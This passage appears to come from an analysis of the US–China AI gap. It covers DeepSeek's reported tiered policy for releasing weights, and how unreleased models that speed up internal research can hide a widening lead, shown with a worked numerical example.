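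Chinese secrecy would have the opposite effect. If DeepSeek kept stronger models to itself, the public lag would grow and China would look further behind than it was. EconoTimes reported on 4 December on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts the company's models into three tiers by comparing them with the best open-weight and frontier systems. According to the document, DeepSeek can publish the weights of first-tier models if certain conditions are met.

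AI that speeds up research inside laboratories is even harder to account for. scaling01 includes this speed-up among the factors that determine how long a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind an American one and both advance at the same speed. The American developer then doubles its speed for six months with the help of an unreleased model. After those six months, the Chinese developer is where the American one was five months earlier, so the lag as usually measured has grown by only one month. But at its unchanged speed, the Chinese developer now needs ten months to reach the American developer's current level. If the American developer also delays its releases, the public may not see even the extra month.

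Chinese developers can use AI in the same way, as Moonshot did when an early version of K3 wrote low-level code for the team. Any Chinese company can now use K3.1 Pro for its own research if it has the chips. The American advantage therefore depends on how much better the unreleased models are at research and how much computing power each side can give its models, and outsiders know neither. If the speed-up is large, the line on Epoch's index should eventually rise by more than 14 points a year, but only after the companies release the models that caused it.
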